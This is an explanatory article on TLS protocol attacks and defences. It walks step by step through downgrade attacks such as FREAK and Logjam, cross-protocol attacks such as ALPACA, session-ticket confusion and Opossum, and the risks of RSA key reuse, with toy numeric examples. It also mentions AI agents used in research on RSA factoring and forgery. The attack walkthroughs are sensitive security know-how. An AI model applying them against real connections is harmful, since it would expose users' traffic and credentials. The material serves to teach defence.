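SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included export cipher suites, as SSLv2 had. The export versions of Diffie-Hellman used primes of at most 512 bits. In the export versions of RSA, a server whose certificate key was longer than 512 bits created a temporary 512-bit key, signed it with the certificate key and sent it in a ServerKeyExchange message. The client then encrypted the premaster secret with the temporary key.

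According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), these sizes were meant to be breakable only by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Academic researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and TLS 1.1 deprecated the export suites. Browsers stopped offering them, but many servers kept accepting them to support old clients.

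In July 2026, Januszewski and Heinrichs (*CUDA-MPQS*, 2026) factored the 1999 number again, using 701 hours of graphics-processor time and 242 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Most of the work took less than 11 hours on 64 processors, even though their method was slower than the best known.

### The server's signature leaves out the cipher suite

In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the server's signature covers its Diffie-Hellman values and the two random values, but not the cipher suite. If an attacker gets Alice's browser and the bank to use different suites, the browser may accept a genuine signature but misinterpret the signed values.

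David Wagner and Bruce Schneier described such an attack on SSL 3.0 in 1996, in an analysis that proved "prescient", as Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) put it in *A Messy State of the Union*. The bank sends a prime p and a number g for Diffie-Hellman, while the attacker tells Alice's browser that the bank chose export RSA. The browser expects an RSA modulus and an exponent, so it takes p as the modulus and g as the exponent, and encrypts the premaster secret s as s^g mod p. RSA encryption is hard to undo because only the key's owner knows the factors of the modulus. A prime has no factors to hide, so anyone can calculate an exponent that reverses the encryption. With p = 23, g = 5 and the secret 7:

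```
Alice's browser sends:    7^5 mod 23 = 17
Reversing exponent:       9, because 5 × 9 = 45 = 2 × 22 + 1     (22 = p − 1)
Attacker computes:        17^9 mod 23 = 7
```

A browser that parses messages strictly would detect the mistake. A Diffie-Hellman message has three values before the signature and an export RSA message has only two, so the browser would find g^x mod p where the signature should be.

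In 2012, Nikos Mavrogiannopoulos and colleagues found two formats that even a strict client could confuse. TLS let a server describe its own elliptic curve as a series of numbers instead of naming a standard one. A client that expects ordinary Diffie-Hellman reads the same bytes as p, g and a public value. The lengths rarely fit, but the server sends a new public value each time, so an occasional message parses correctly and contains values that the attacker can break.

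The attacker needs about 2^40 signed messages, roughly a trillion, before one works. Because every signature covers the client's random value, the attacker can't collect signed messages in advance for a particular victim. The attack is conceivable only for someone content to break one connection out of a great many. Popular open-source servers also didn't support custom curves. Neither this attack nor the one from 1996 put much pressure on anyone to change the signature.

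### Logjam, message by message

Export Diffie-Hellman and ordinary Diffie-Hellman use exactly the same message format. Only the length of the prime differs, so the client doesn't have to misread anything. Suppose that Alice's browser supports only ordinary Diffie-Hellman, while the bank's server also accepts the export version:

1. Alice's browser sends its ClientHello. The attacker replaces the list of cipher suites with a single export suite and forwards the message to the bank.
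2. The bank chooses the export suite and names it in its ServerHello. The attacker writes in an ordinary Diffie-Hellman suite from Alice's list and forwards the message with the random value unchanged.
3. The bank sends its certificate and a ServerKeyExchange message with a 512-bit prime p, g and g^x mod p. The attacker forwards both unchanged. The signature is valid, and Alice's browser takes the short prime for the bank's choice.
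4. Alice's browser sends g^y mod p, followed by its Finished message.
5. The attacker works out x from g^x mod p, raises Alice's value to the power x and obtains the premaster secret. The master secret and the traffic keys follow from it.
6. The attacker computes the Finished message that fits Alice's transcript and sends it to her in the bank's name.

Alice's transcript contains an ordinary cipher suite, while the bank's contains an export suite. Alice would have detected the mismatch from the bank's own Finished message, but she never receives it. The attacker can now read what she sends and answer as the bank.

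### One week per prime, one minute per connection

The attacker has to complete step 5 while Alice's browser is waiting. Finding x, which is called computing a discrete logarithm, takes about a week from scratch for a 512-bit prime. But nearly all of the work depends only on p, so an attacker can do that part in advance and reuse the result.

The course notes in TLSeminar's *Downgrade Attacks* explain the principle with a simple method called index calculus. The attacker first makes a table that shows which powers of g give small prime numbers. To break a connection, the attacker multiplies the server's value by g until the remainder is a product of those small primes, then adds up the exponents from the table. With p = 23 and g = 5, exponents repeat every 22 steps, and three entries are enough to break two different servers:

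```
Table:               5^2 = 2      5^16 = 3      5^1 = 5      (all mod 23)

Server A sends 11:   11 × 5 mod 23 = 9 = 3 × 3
                     x + 1 = 16 + 16 = 32, or 10 after subtracting 22, so x = 9

Server B sends 17:   17 × 5 mod 23 = 16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2
                     x + 1 = 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, so x = 7
```

Adrian and colleagues used a much faster relative of this method, the number field sieve. The preparation for each prime took seven days and about 89,000 hours of processor time, and each connection then took about 70 seconds on average. Newer software and hardware could have cut the preparation to about two days by 2017.

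In practice, servers used the primes that came with their software. If they had generated their own, an attacker would have had to repeat the preparation for each one. Of the popular websites that accepted export Diffie-Hellman, 82% used the same prime, which was built into many versions of the Apache web server, and another 10% used a second prime. Mathematicians had long known that the preparation could be reused, but Adrian and colleagues wrote that this knowledge "seems to have been lost among practitioners".

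Seventy seconds is a long time for a handshake, but some programs, such as the download tool curl, wait that long. Firefox restarted its timer whenever it received a TLS warning message, so an attacker could keep a connection open indefinitely by sending warnings. Some servers also reused x, which let an attacker who had broken one connection attack later ones immediately. Microsoft's library reused it for two hours. Other browsers used a shortcut called False Start, sending their first encrypted request before they had received the server's Finished message. An attacker could record that request and decrypt it later, even if the connection timed out.

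### FREAK and the bug it needed

FREAK uses the same gap in the signature, but with RSA. Alice's browser asks for ordinary RSA key exchange, but the attacker asks the bank for export RSA and passes the same random values to both sides. The bank replies with a temporary 512-bit key and a valid signature over that key and the random values. The attacker forwards this message to Alice, factors the short key, decrypts the premaster secret and forges the Finished message.

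In an ordinary RSA handshake the server never sends a ServerKeyExchange message, so a browser that receives one should end the connection, which would stop this attack. Several TLS libraries instead accepted the message and used its short key in place of the long one in the certificate.

Beurdouche and colleagues trace the bug to how programmers combined the cipher suites. The TLS standard specifies the order of messages for each kind of handshake, but leaves programmers to write one piece of code that handles them all. Suppose that one suite uses messages A and B, and another uses C and D. A programmer might easily write code that accepts A or C, and then B or D. That code also accepts A followed by D, a protocol that nobody designed or analysed.

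The researchers looked for such mistakes by taking valid handshakes and leaving out messages, repeating them or switching midway to a message from another kind of handshake. They tested eight libraries this way and found serious flaws in six. The bug behind FREAK affected libraries including those used by Safari, Internet Explorer and the Android browser.

TLS still contributed to FREAK because the bank's signature did not name the cipher suite. If it had, Alice's browser would have checked it against ordinary RSA and rejected the signature for export RSA. Clients also contributed to Logjam by accepting 512-bit primes, but Adrian and colleagues class it as a flaw in TLS itself because a client that followed the standard exactly was vulnerable.

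| | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's browser asks for | Ordinary RSA | Ordinary Diffie-Hellman |
| The bank signs | A temporary 512-bit RSA key | A public value for a 512-bit prime |
| Alice's browser wrongly accepts | A message that does not belong in the handshake | A prime that is too short |
| The attacker's work | Several hours for each server key | A week for each prime, then about a minute for each connection |
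| Servers affected in 2015 | More than 25% of HTTPS servers | 8.4% of the million most popular sites; 3.4% of HTTPS servers with trusted certificates |

Factoring a key for FREAK took hours, but many servers kept the same temporary key until someone restarted them. An attacker could therefore download the key, factor it and then impersonate the server for days.

Library developers fixed the bug that allowed FREAK. Browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short primes, and Google removed this form of Diffie-Hellman from Chrome. None of these repairs changed what a TLS 1.2 server signs.

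### What downgrade resilience means

Even the miTLS proof, which covers negotiation, doesn't guarantee that the parties end up with the best algorithms that both support.

Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016), in *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols*, defined the missing property. Each party starts with a configuration, which lists the versions and algorithms it accepts and its order of preference. A function called Nego gives the choice that two configurations lead to when nobody interferes. A condition called DP picks out the pairs of configurations that the protocol should protect. A protocol is downgrade secure if an active attacker cannot change the result for those pairs:

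```
if DP(client's configuration, server's configuration) holds,
then the mode in use = Nego(client's configuration, server's configuration)
```

If a protocol satisfies this definition, administrators can prevent attacks on a weak option by switching off the settings that would normally lead to it. This was not enough in Logjam. Alice's browser had no export suites, so the two sides would never have chosen one without an attacker, but the attacker could still get one used because the server accepted it.

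The signature must cover the original list of options as well as the chosen cipher suite. Bhargavan and colleagues show why with a small example. One party sends a list of the Diffie-Hellman groups (pairs of p and g) it accepts, and the other picks a group and signs its choice. If both accept a weak group as a last resort, an attacker can delete the strong ones from the list. The second party then honestly picks the weak group and signs it, and the first party accepts it because it did offer that group.

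SSH passes the test when both sides log in with public keys, because each signs all the messages that determine the outcome. TLS up to version 1.2 fails in general. Bhargavan and colleagues also found new downgrade attacks on the VPN protocol IKEv2 and on ZRTP, which encrypts internet phone calls, though careful configuration can prevent them.

### How TLS 1.3 protects the negotiation

In TLS 1.3, the server signs the handshake transcript so far, including the client's original list of options and the server's choice. An attacker who edits either hello message would have to forge a signature under the server's long-term key, and breaking a weak key exchange no longer helps. The standard also removes weak options, including export suites and RSA key exchange, and replaces server-chosen primes with a fixed list of primes at least 2,048 bits long.

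An attacker can try to avoid all this by editing the ClientHello so that it offers only TLS 1.2, which has none of these protections. An early draft of TLS 1.3 was open to such an attack, as Bhargavan and colleagues showed. They worked out a remedy with the designers, which went into the next draft. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but agrees to an older version puts a fixed marker in the last eight bytes of its random value:

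```
TLS 1.2:             44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 01      ("DOWNGRD" and the number 1)
TLS 1.1 or older:    44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 00      ("DOWNGRD" and the number 0)
```

If Alice's browser offered TLS 1.3 and sees this marker, it ends the connection. The attacker can't remove the marker from a Diffie-Hellman handshake, because even the old signature covers the server's random value, which contains it. But if the server still allows RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2, it signs nothing in that exchange. An attacker who can decrypt the premaster secret during the handshake, as in the fast version of DROWN, can then remove the marker and forge the Finished message.

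### When the client retries with an older version

These protections compare what the client offered with what the server received, so they help much less when the client itself offers an old version. Some old servers dropped the connection when offered a version they didn't recognize, and browsers used to respond by retrying with a lower one. Bhargavan and colleagues describe this as an improvised negotiation that developers built on top of the protocol. An attacker can trigger the retry by blocking the first attempt.

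The second ClientHello does offer only the older version, so both sides record the same transcript, and every signature and check value is correct. In October 2014, three researchers at Google published POODLE, an attack that blocks successive connection attempts until the browser falls back to SSL 3.0, then uses a flaw in that version's padding to recover login cookies.

The marker helps only if the browser still takes its own TLS 1.3 support into account during the retry. For a TLS library that an application has limited to TLS 1.2, the marker is no reason to abort the connection, because a genuine TLS 1.2 client receives the same marker whenever it contacts a newer server.

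In 2015, the IETF standardised a direct remedy. When a client retries a connection, it adds a signalling value to its list of cipher suites, much as in RFC 5746. A server that recognises the value refuses the connection if it supports a newer version than the client is offering. This protects only connections to servers that recognise the value. TLS 1.3 also reduces the need to retry, because clients list their newest versions in a separate field that old servers ignore.

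### Moving to post-quantum algorithms

A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Recent results from Google and the start-up Oratomic suggest that this could happen sooner than many scientists had predicted, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. During the move to algorithms that resist quantum computers, most servers and browsers will support both the old and the new algorithms.

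TLS 1.3 protects key exchange well against downgrades. An attacker who deletes the post-quantum option from a ClientHello would have to forge the server's signature, which nobody can yet do. But a post-quantum key makes the ClientHello more than a kilobyte longer, which some old network equipment can't handle. If a browser responded to failures by retrying without the new key, an attacker could again force a downgrade by causing failures.

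Signatures are harder to protect. Suppose the bank has a post-quantum certificate, but Alice's browser still accepts ordinary ones because many sites have nothing else. An attacker with a quantum computer could calculate the private key for one of the bank's ordinary certificates, present that certificate and sign a consistent transcript. Alice's browser couldn't distinguish this from a connection to a bank that had never upgraded. In 2025, Yaron Sheffer and Tirumaleswar Reddy proposed that servers commit to using post-quantum certificates for a certain period. The browser would store this commitment and reject ordinary certificates from the site until the period ended. This wouldn't protect a browser's first visit to the site.

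### The falling cost of breaking 1024-bit keys

After Logjam, Adrian and colleagues recommended that servers use primes of at least 2,048 bits. They asked browsers to reject only primes below 1,024 bits, because so many servers used 1,024-bit primes. They estimated very roughly that preparing to attack one 1,024-bit prime would take 6 million years of processor time, or one year on special hardware costing about $13 million. In 2015, that preparation would have let an attacker listen in on connections to 18% of the most popular websites, or 37% with a downgrade attack. Preparing for a second prime would have exposed about two thirds of the VPN servers that used IKE. Adrian and colleagues argued that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having already done such preparation, though the documents did not prove it.

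In November 2026, Google DeepMind and academic cryptographers published a method that lets an attacker share much of the preparation for factoring different 1024-bit RSA keys (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). This weakens an apparent advantage of RSA, which is that each server has its own modulus and an attacker has to factor each separately. The preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key, and each further key then takes about 30 times less. DeepMind estimates that factoring one such key directly would take between 500,000 and a million years of processor time, so further keys would take roughly 17,000 to 33,000 years each. These figures come from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet implemented the method.

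The DeepMind team did carry out a second attack, which forges a 1024-bit RSA signature without factoring the key. Two AI agents wrote the software and ran the computation in 3.2 days on up to 300,000 processor cores. It took 391 years of processor time, compared with 1,380 in another group's experiment in September. The attacker first needs about 4 billion signatures on data they choose. That rules out an ordinary TLS server, which signs a hash it computes itself, but some security hardware signs data that the calling program has already prepared. The team tested the attack on a software imitation of such a device.

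*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that neither result threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more. But the largest RSA challenge number factored so far is getting closer to 1,024 bits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 years of graphics-processor time. An operator who keeps a 1024-bit key for old clients could until now assume that no attacker would spend enough to break one server's key. If attackers can share the preparation, they no longer need a single target worth the whole cost.

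## Can one secure protocol break another that shares its keys or certificates?

Operators can stop DROWN, FREAK and Logjam by switching off obsolete options. This does not work when two protocols are each secure alone and become vulnerable only when run together.

### The chosen-protocol attack

John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and David Wagner presented the general form of this problem at a workshop in April 1997 and published it in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (1998). In their attack, the attacker writes a new protocol that uses the same keys as the target. The new protocol is very strong on its own, but its messages help the attacker break the target. Canetti, Meadows and Syverson note in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* that such a protocol exists for every cryptographic protocol, provided the two share some secret information.

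A small example needs only a shared key and a PRF, used here without a label. Suppose Alice's phone and her bank share a secret key K. They use protocol P to set up encrypted connections. Later the bank adds protocol Q, which checks that the phone is present:

```
P    phone sends:     N1     (16 random bytes)
     bank sends:      N2     (16 random bytes)
     both compute:    session key = PRF(K, N1 + N2)

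Q    bank sends:      X      (32 random bytes)
     phone replies:   PRF(K, X)
```

P is secure by itself, because an eavesdropper sees N1 and N2 but can't compute the session key without K. Q is secure by itself too, because only the phone can answer a fresh challenge. But if the phone runs both, an attacker can record N1 and N2 from a run of P and later send them to the phone as the challenge X. The phone replies with the session key, which the attacker uses to decrypt the recorded connection.

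The attack works only if the phone uses K in the same function for both protocols and answers a challenge without verifying its sender or purpose. If each protocol included its own label in the PRF input, the reply would reveal nothing about the session key.

A bank is unlikely to adopt a protocol written by a criminal, and Kelsey had trouble finding real cases at first, according to a message quoted in *Re: chosen protocol attack* (Keromytis, 1997). But the attacker may only have to persuade the customer. *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a hypothetical pornographic website that asks visitors to prove their age by signing a random-looking number with their phones. The site's owners order gold coins in a visitor's name, and the number is the transaction data the coin dealer needs signed. Once the visitor signs, the owners collect the gold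 and shut down the site before the card statements arrive. This works if people use one key for both purposes and can't read what they sign. Anderson adds that in the 1990s a weakness of this kind got into the international standards for digital signatures and authentication.

Canetti and colleagues show that an ordinary application can do the same damage with no malicious designer involved. They took an old protocol in which a trusted server gives Alice a session key for talking to Bob, and strengthened it until every message identified the protocol, the sender, the recipient and the step. Recipients reject anything that isn't the next correct message. Then they added an application in which a monitoring device encrypts any challenge it receives, to show that a guard is standing next to it. If Alice is such a device, the attack runs as follows:

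1. Alice receives the session key and forwards Bob's encrypted copy. The attacker intercepts it, so Bob never learns of the key.
2. Alice now expects Bob to confirm by encrypting a certain text under the session key. The attacker sends her that text, unencrypted, as a challenge from the monitoring application.
3. Alice encrypts the challenge, as the application requires, and the attacker sends her own answer back to her as Bob's confirmation.

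Alice believes she has completed a handshake with Bob, who never took part. The attack works only if the application uses the session key before the handshake finishes. Canetti and colleagues point out that a programmer could easily think this early use is safe, since the protocol is so explicit about whom the key is for.

### A search through published protocols

These examples show that harmful pairs exist, but they were built for that purpose. *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks* (Cremers, 2006) searched for unintended harmful pairs among 30 protocols from the research literature, assuming that the protocols shared keys and ran in the same environment. It found that 23 of the 30 were vulnerable to an attack that used messages from another protocol.

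The count depends heavily on which kinds of data a recipient can confuse in the model. In a type-flaw attack, the attacker passes off one kind of data as another, such as a name as a random number. Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade, in *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*, describe one between the Woo-Lam and Denning-Sacco protocols. In Woo-Lam, Bob receives a name and a random number and encrypts them under the key he shares with a trusted server. In Denning-Sacco, the same server sends Bob a name, a new session key and the time, encrypted under that same key. The attacker gives Bob an invented session key and time in place of the random number, lets Bob encrypt them, and returns the result to him as a message from the server, so Bob accepts a key that the attacker chose. The attack fails if Bob can distinguish a random number from a key followed by a time, and Blot and colleagues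 found no other attack for this pair.

Blot and colleagues also checked Cremers's results with the Tamarin prover, this time ruling out type flaws, and got the same answers as Cremers's tool, Scyther. Their table lists ten pairs with attacks, in which eight different protocols fail. With type flaws allowed, they put the number of pairs above 100, too many to model by hand. Most of the 23 vulnerable protocols therefore seem to fail only because of type flaws, which clear message formats would prevent. But eight of the ten remaining pairs include a failure that the researchers couldn't attribute to an existing flaw in either protocol.

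Few of these 30 protocols ever ran side by side with shared keys, so the search is weak evidence of how often such attacks threaten real systems. On the web, though, millions of servers share certificates.

### ALPACA: a web request reaches a mail server

A TLS certificate names one or more hosts, but not an application protocol or a port, the number that identifies which of a machine's services a connection is for. Many organisations use a wildcard certificate, which covers every host under a domain. A certificate for `*.bank.example` is valid for the bank's mail and file servers as well as its website.

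Brinkmann, Dresen and colleagues, in *ALPACA* (2021), turned this into an attack on web users. Suppose that the attacker controls the network between Alice and her bank, and has also lured her to a malicious web page:

1. A script on the malicious page makes Alice's browser send a request to the bank's website. The attacker redirects the connection to the bank's file server, which uses the file transfer protocol FTP over TLS.
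2. The browser and the file server complete a normal handshake. The browser checks the certificate against the name it asked for, and finds it valid.
3. The browser sends its encrypted request, which includes Alice's login cookie and some text that the script chose. The file server reads the request line by line as FTP commands. It rejects most lines, but carries out those that happen to be valid commands.

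Alice's browser and the file server record the same transcript and share a key that nobody else knows, so the attacker hasn't broken the encryption, and everything proved about the handshake still holds. Unlike in DROWN, the two servers don't need the same private key, as long as the file server's certificate is valid for the website's name.

What the attacker can do next depends on the server's features. *ALPACA Attack*, the researchers' website, describes three variants:

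- **Upload.** The commands make the server store the rest of the request in a place the attacker can read, and the attacker takes the cookie from there.
- **Download.** The attacker has already put a file containing a script on the server. The commands make the server send this file, and Alice's browser runs the script as part of the bank's website.
- **Reflection.** The server repeats part of the request in its error message. If that part contains a script, the browser may run it in the same way.

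The last two also require a browser that accepts a file server's reply as a web page. The upload variant doesn't, because the attack has already succeeded once the request arrives.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested redirection to FTP servers and to servers for the mail protocols SMTP, IMAP and POP3. In an internet-wide scan, they found 1.4 million web servers whose traffic an attacker could redirect to a server that has a compatible certificate but runs another protocol. For 114,000 of these, about one in twelve, the other server ran software that an attacker could exploit. Redirection breaks authentication in all 1.4 million cases, but whether it leads to a usable attack depends on details such as how many errors a mail server tolerates, and an update can change those at any time.

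### Strict checks of the protocol and the host name

TLS already has fields for the information that certificates lack. The client lists the application protocols it is willing to use, such as HTTP, in the Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN) field and gives the host name it wants to reach in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field. Both fields are in the ClientHello, so the transcript covers them and an attacker can't change them unnoticed.

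The attack succeeds because many servers ignore these fields. A strict server ends the handshake if the client's ALPN list doesn't include the server's protocol, or if the client's SNI field names a host that the server doesn't serve. In the example, the file server would find HTTP in the list instead of its own protocol and refuse the connection before Alice's browser sent the cookie. Servers need to check both fields because two websites can use the same protocol and two services can share a host.

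When an attacker redirects a connection, the server that the attacker picks is responsible for the ALPN check. Updating the bank's web server and Alice's browser doesn't help as long as one old mail server has a compatible certificate and ignores ALPN. Browsers could prevent this by refusing any server that doesn't confirm the protocol, but they would then also refuse harmless web servers that lack ALPN. Browser makers faced the same choice in 2010 with servers that didn't support RFC 5746.

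Other programs have less protection than browsers. If an old mail program sends no ALPN list, a strict server has nothing to check and must either accept the connection or reject all such programs. The researchers therefore advised developers to add the countermeasures to clients and servers for every protocol, without waiting for an attack on each one.

### Two websites on one certificate

Browsers can also be sent to the wrong web server, and ALPN doesn't prevent this because both servers use HTTP. One server often hosts many websites, called virtual hosts, and uses the requested name to choose which one to show. *TLS Virtual Host Confusion* (adl, 2014), a bug report by Antoine Delignat-Lavaud of the French research institute Inria, explains the risk. Suppose two servers host different domains but have a certificate that covers both. An attacker who controls the domain name system, which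 translates names into network addresses, can send visitors of the first domain to the second server. If that server doesn't recognise the name, it may respond with its own site. If the attacker also controls part of that site, they can show visitors a page that their browsers attribute to the first domain.

Delignat-Lavaud and Bhargavan (2014), in *Virtual Host Confusion*, write that people often misread server authentication in HTTPS as identifying a single site, when the server may be responsible for any of a large set of sites. A server could stop the simple version of the attack by refusing to serve unknown names. But SPDY, a forerunner of HTTP/2, deliberately let a browser save time by reusing a connection to one site for requests to another, so the name in the handshake and the name in a request could legitimately differ. A server that required the names to match would break this feature.

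HTTP/2 also lets a server send files that the browser hasn't requested, and researchers have used this to plant content under another site's name. *Origin-Bound Validation for HTTP Server-Initiated Delivery* (Chen, March 2026) proposed additional checks on which site's name a server may use for such content.

### Session tickets that open the wrong door

The slides for Delignat-Lavaud's 2014 work *The BEAST Wins Again* listed shared session storage among the ways to confuse websites. In 2025, *STEK Sharing is Not Caring*, by Hebrok, Storm and colleagues, showed how far this problem extended. The paper concerns the session tickets that clients present to resume a session. A server encrypts these tickets under a session ticket encryption key (STEK), and hosting companies may use one STEK for many websites.

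The browser accepts a resumed session without a certificate because only the original server should be able to decrypt the ticket. If several websites share the ticket key, that reasoning fails. Suppose that Alice has a ticket from bank.example, and that the attacker rents evil.example from the same hosting company:

1. Alice's browser returns to the bank and presents its ticket. The attacker redirects the connection to the machine that serves evil.example.
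2. That machine has the same ticket key, so it can decrypt the ticket and resume the session.
3. The machine has no site called bank.example and answers with the attacker's page. The browser displays it as the bank's.

Unlike ALPACA and the 2014 attack, this attack doesn't need a certificate that covers both names. The bank's visitors would be exposed even if the bank had its own certificate and private key.

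A second attack targets the server, and the attacker doesn't need to control the network. Suppose a company runs a public site and an internal site on one machine, and each accepts client certificates from different people. A user with access only to the public site logs in there, receives a session ticket and presents it to the internal site. The server treats the resumed session as proof that it has already checked the user's certificate, but it checked the certificate against the public site's list.

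Hebrok and colleagues found this second fault in all four web servers they analysed: Apache, nginx, LiteSpeed and Caddy. Their scans also found six groups of hosting providers vulnerable to the first attack, including the content delivery company Fastly. Apache's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-23048* (2025), covers versions 2.4.35 to 2.4.63 and sessions under TLS 1.3. An existing Apache setting for strict SNI checks prevented the bypass, but administrators had to turn it on.

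### Opossum: same server, same protocol, different starting point

Strict checks compare host names and application protocols. *Opossum Attack* (Merget, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works even when both are correct. It exploits the two ways in which many protocols can start TLS. With implicit TLS, the client connects to a separate port and encryption begins immediately, as on port 443 for the web. With opportunistic TLS, the client connects without encryption and then asks the server to switch to TLS.

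After an implicit handshake in HTTP, the client sends the first message. After a switch, the server does, CyberInsider explains, because it still has to answer the request that asked for the switch. An attacker on the network can combine the two:

1. Alice's browser opens an implicit TLS connection to the bank. The attacker holds back its ClientHello.
2. The attacker connects to the bank's unencrypted port, requests a file and asks the server to switch to TLS.
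3. The server agrees, and the attacker forwards Alice's handshake to it. The handshake succeeds, with the right certificate, host name and application protocol.
4. The server answers the attacker's request over the new encrypted connection. Alice's browser has sent a request of its own and takes this file for the reply.
5. The reply to Alice's real request arrives next. If she makes another request over the same connection, her browser matches that reply to the wrong page, and all later replies stay one step behind.

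As in the 2009 renegotiation attack, the attacker sends a request first and the server then continues with Alice on the same connection. The RFC 5746 check doesn't detect the change from the attacker to Alice, because this is the first TLS handshake for both Alice's browser and the server.

On the web, the immediate effect is that an attacker can make a browser show a different file from the same server (Böck, 2025, *Opossum attack / Opportunistic HTTP (RFC 2817) insecure*). This can do harm if the site lets users upload files, or if a page behaves differently under another address. Disabling opportunistic TLS stops the attack, and few websites need it because browsers use implicit TLS. Apache removed support for opportunistic TLS in version 2.4.64. Mail operators have a harder choice because both kinds are common in email. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Opossum Attack* reports that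 the attack breaks formal security guarantees in protocols such as FTP, but describes practical exploits only for the web.

### TLS, certificates or applications?

The four attacks differ in what the two services share, so no single repair covers them all:

| Attack | What makes it possible | What the client and server disagree about | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPACA | A certificate valid for both hosts | The application protocol | Strict ALPN, and strict SNI where the host names differ |
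| Virtual-host confusion | A certificate valid for both sites | The website | Refusing unknown host names |
| Session-ticket confusion | A shared ticket key | The website, or whose certificates it accepts | Tickets tied to one site |
| Opossum | One server with two ways to start TLS | Who sends the first message | Switching off opportunistic TLS |

The case for blaming certificate practice is the weakest. Organisations should give each service its own certificate where they can, because this makes ALPACA and virtual-host confusion much harder. But separate certificates don't protect services that share a hostname, and they don't prevent Opossum or attacks that use shared ticket keys.

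The individual applications are also hard to fault, because their programmers would have had to anticipate attacks on websites they had never heard of. Tolerating a few malformed lines is useful in a mail server, as is showing a default page in a web server, and neither behavior puts anyone at risk until the server shares a certificate with another service.

The designers of TLS kept it independent of the application, so mail, file transfer and the web can all use it. Delignat-Lavaud and Bhargavan attribute the virtual-host problem partly to people who assume TLS guarantees more than it does. But in ALPACA, the file server receives a ClientHello that specifies HTTP and continues with the connection anyway. Server software therefore has the information it needs to refuse the connection, and refusing has little downside. Canetti and colleagues recommend making such repairs as close to the protocol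 as possible, because a repair there is made once rather than in every application. By that rule, TLS libraries should reject a wrong name or protocol unless an administrator turns the check off.

Opossum is the exception, because the ClientHello contains nothing that a stricter library could reject. The Technology Innovation Institute places the flaw in the standards, which use the same ALPN protocol name for connections that start with TLS and connections that switch to it later, although the two begin with different messages. If the names were different, the check that stops ALPACA would also stop Opossum.

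## When can one key safely serve two purposes?

RSA uses the same operation for decrypting and signing, which is to raise a number to the private exponent d. Without padding, this makes it dangerous to use one key for both. Take n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, and suppose that Alice sends her bank the number 7:

```
Alice encrypts 7:        7^3 mod 55   = 13
The bank "signs" 13:     13^27 mod 55 = 7
```

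An attacker who intercepts the ciphertext 13 can decrypt it by asking the bank to sign it. Even if the bank refuses to sign any number it has received as a ciphertext, the attacker can disguise 13 by multiplying it by 2^3, which gives 49 modulo 55. The bank's signature on 49 is 14, and half of that is the plaintext, 7.

Real systems pad their messages, which blocks this trick, but Bleichenbacher's attack showed that padding does not always stop an attacker from using one operation, decryption or signing, to perform the other. The usual advice is therefore key separation. *Securely Combining Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Haber and Pinkas, 2001) argued that this is often stricter than necessary, and that an encryption scheme and a signature scheme can in many cases use related keys safely.

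### Joint security

To prove that one key can safely serve two purposes, cryptographers need a definition of security in which the attacker can exploit both uses. Haber and Pinkas introduced one, now called joint security. It consists of two games, and in both the attacker can request decryptions and signatures.

- **Encryption.** The attacker submits two messages of equal length and receives an encryption of one of them. It wins if it can tell which one noticeably more than half the time. The only request it may not make is to have that ciphertext decrypted.
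- **Signatures.** The attacker wins if it produces a valid signature on a message that it never asked to have signed.

Unpadded RSA is insecure in both games. In the first, the attacker decrypts the ciphertext by requesting a signature on it, and in the second, the attacker forges a signature on any number by requesting its decryption.

Two schemes that are each secure alone can also fail when used together. Paterson, Schuldt and colleagues (2011) built an extreme example in *On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature, Revisited*. Their signing algorithm attaches the secret decryption key to every signature, and their decryption algorithm returns the secret signing key when given a malformed ciphertext. Each scheme is secure alone because the key it leaks is used only by the other, but using both reveals both secret keys. Each pair of schemes therefore needs its own proof of joint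 security.

### Three positive results and their conditions

A cryptographer proves encryption secure by showing how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a hard mathematical problem. The program must answer the attacker's requests without knowing the private key. Proving joint security is harder because these include requests for signatures. If the program could sign with only the public key, so could anyone, and the signature scheme would be insecure.

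Haber and Pinkas got around this in two ways. The first was to assume a random oracle, an idealised hash function. The program in the proof chooses the oracle's outputs, which a real forger cannot do, so it can produce signatures that look valid. The second was to let the two keys share only some components and reserve the others for either encryption or signing. According to Paterson and colleagues, none of the schemes that Haber and Pinkas proved secure without a random oracle used exactly the same key for both purposes.

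In *Universal Padding Schemes for RSA*, Coron, Joye and colleagues (2002) showed that PSS, a padding method designed for signatures, also works for encryption, and that one RSA key can safely serve both purposes at the same time. Their proof needs a random oracle and, as Komano and Ohta (2004) point out in *Efficient Universal Padding Schemes for Multiplicative Trapdoor One-way Permutation*, a stronger assumption about RSA than usual. The usual assumption is that nobody can recover the whole input of the RSA operation from its output. The proof for PSS encryption assumes that nobody can recover even a certain part of the input. Komano and Ohta designed other padding methods for which the usual assumption is enough.

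Paterson and colleagues removed the random oracle. Their general method starts from identity-based encryption, in which anyone can encrypt to a name using one master public key, and the holder of the master secret can compute a decryption key for any name. The method uses these decryption keys in two ways:

```
Sign message m:      the signature is the decryption key for the name  0 + m

Encrypt message m:   create a fresh one-time signature key pair (public part v)
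                     encrypt m to the name  1 + v
                     sign the ciphertext with the one-time key and attach v
```

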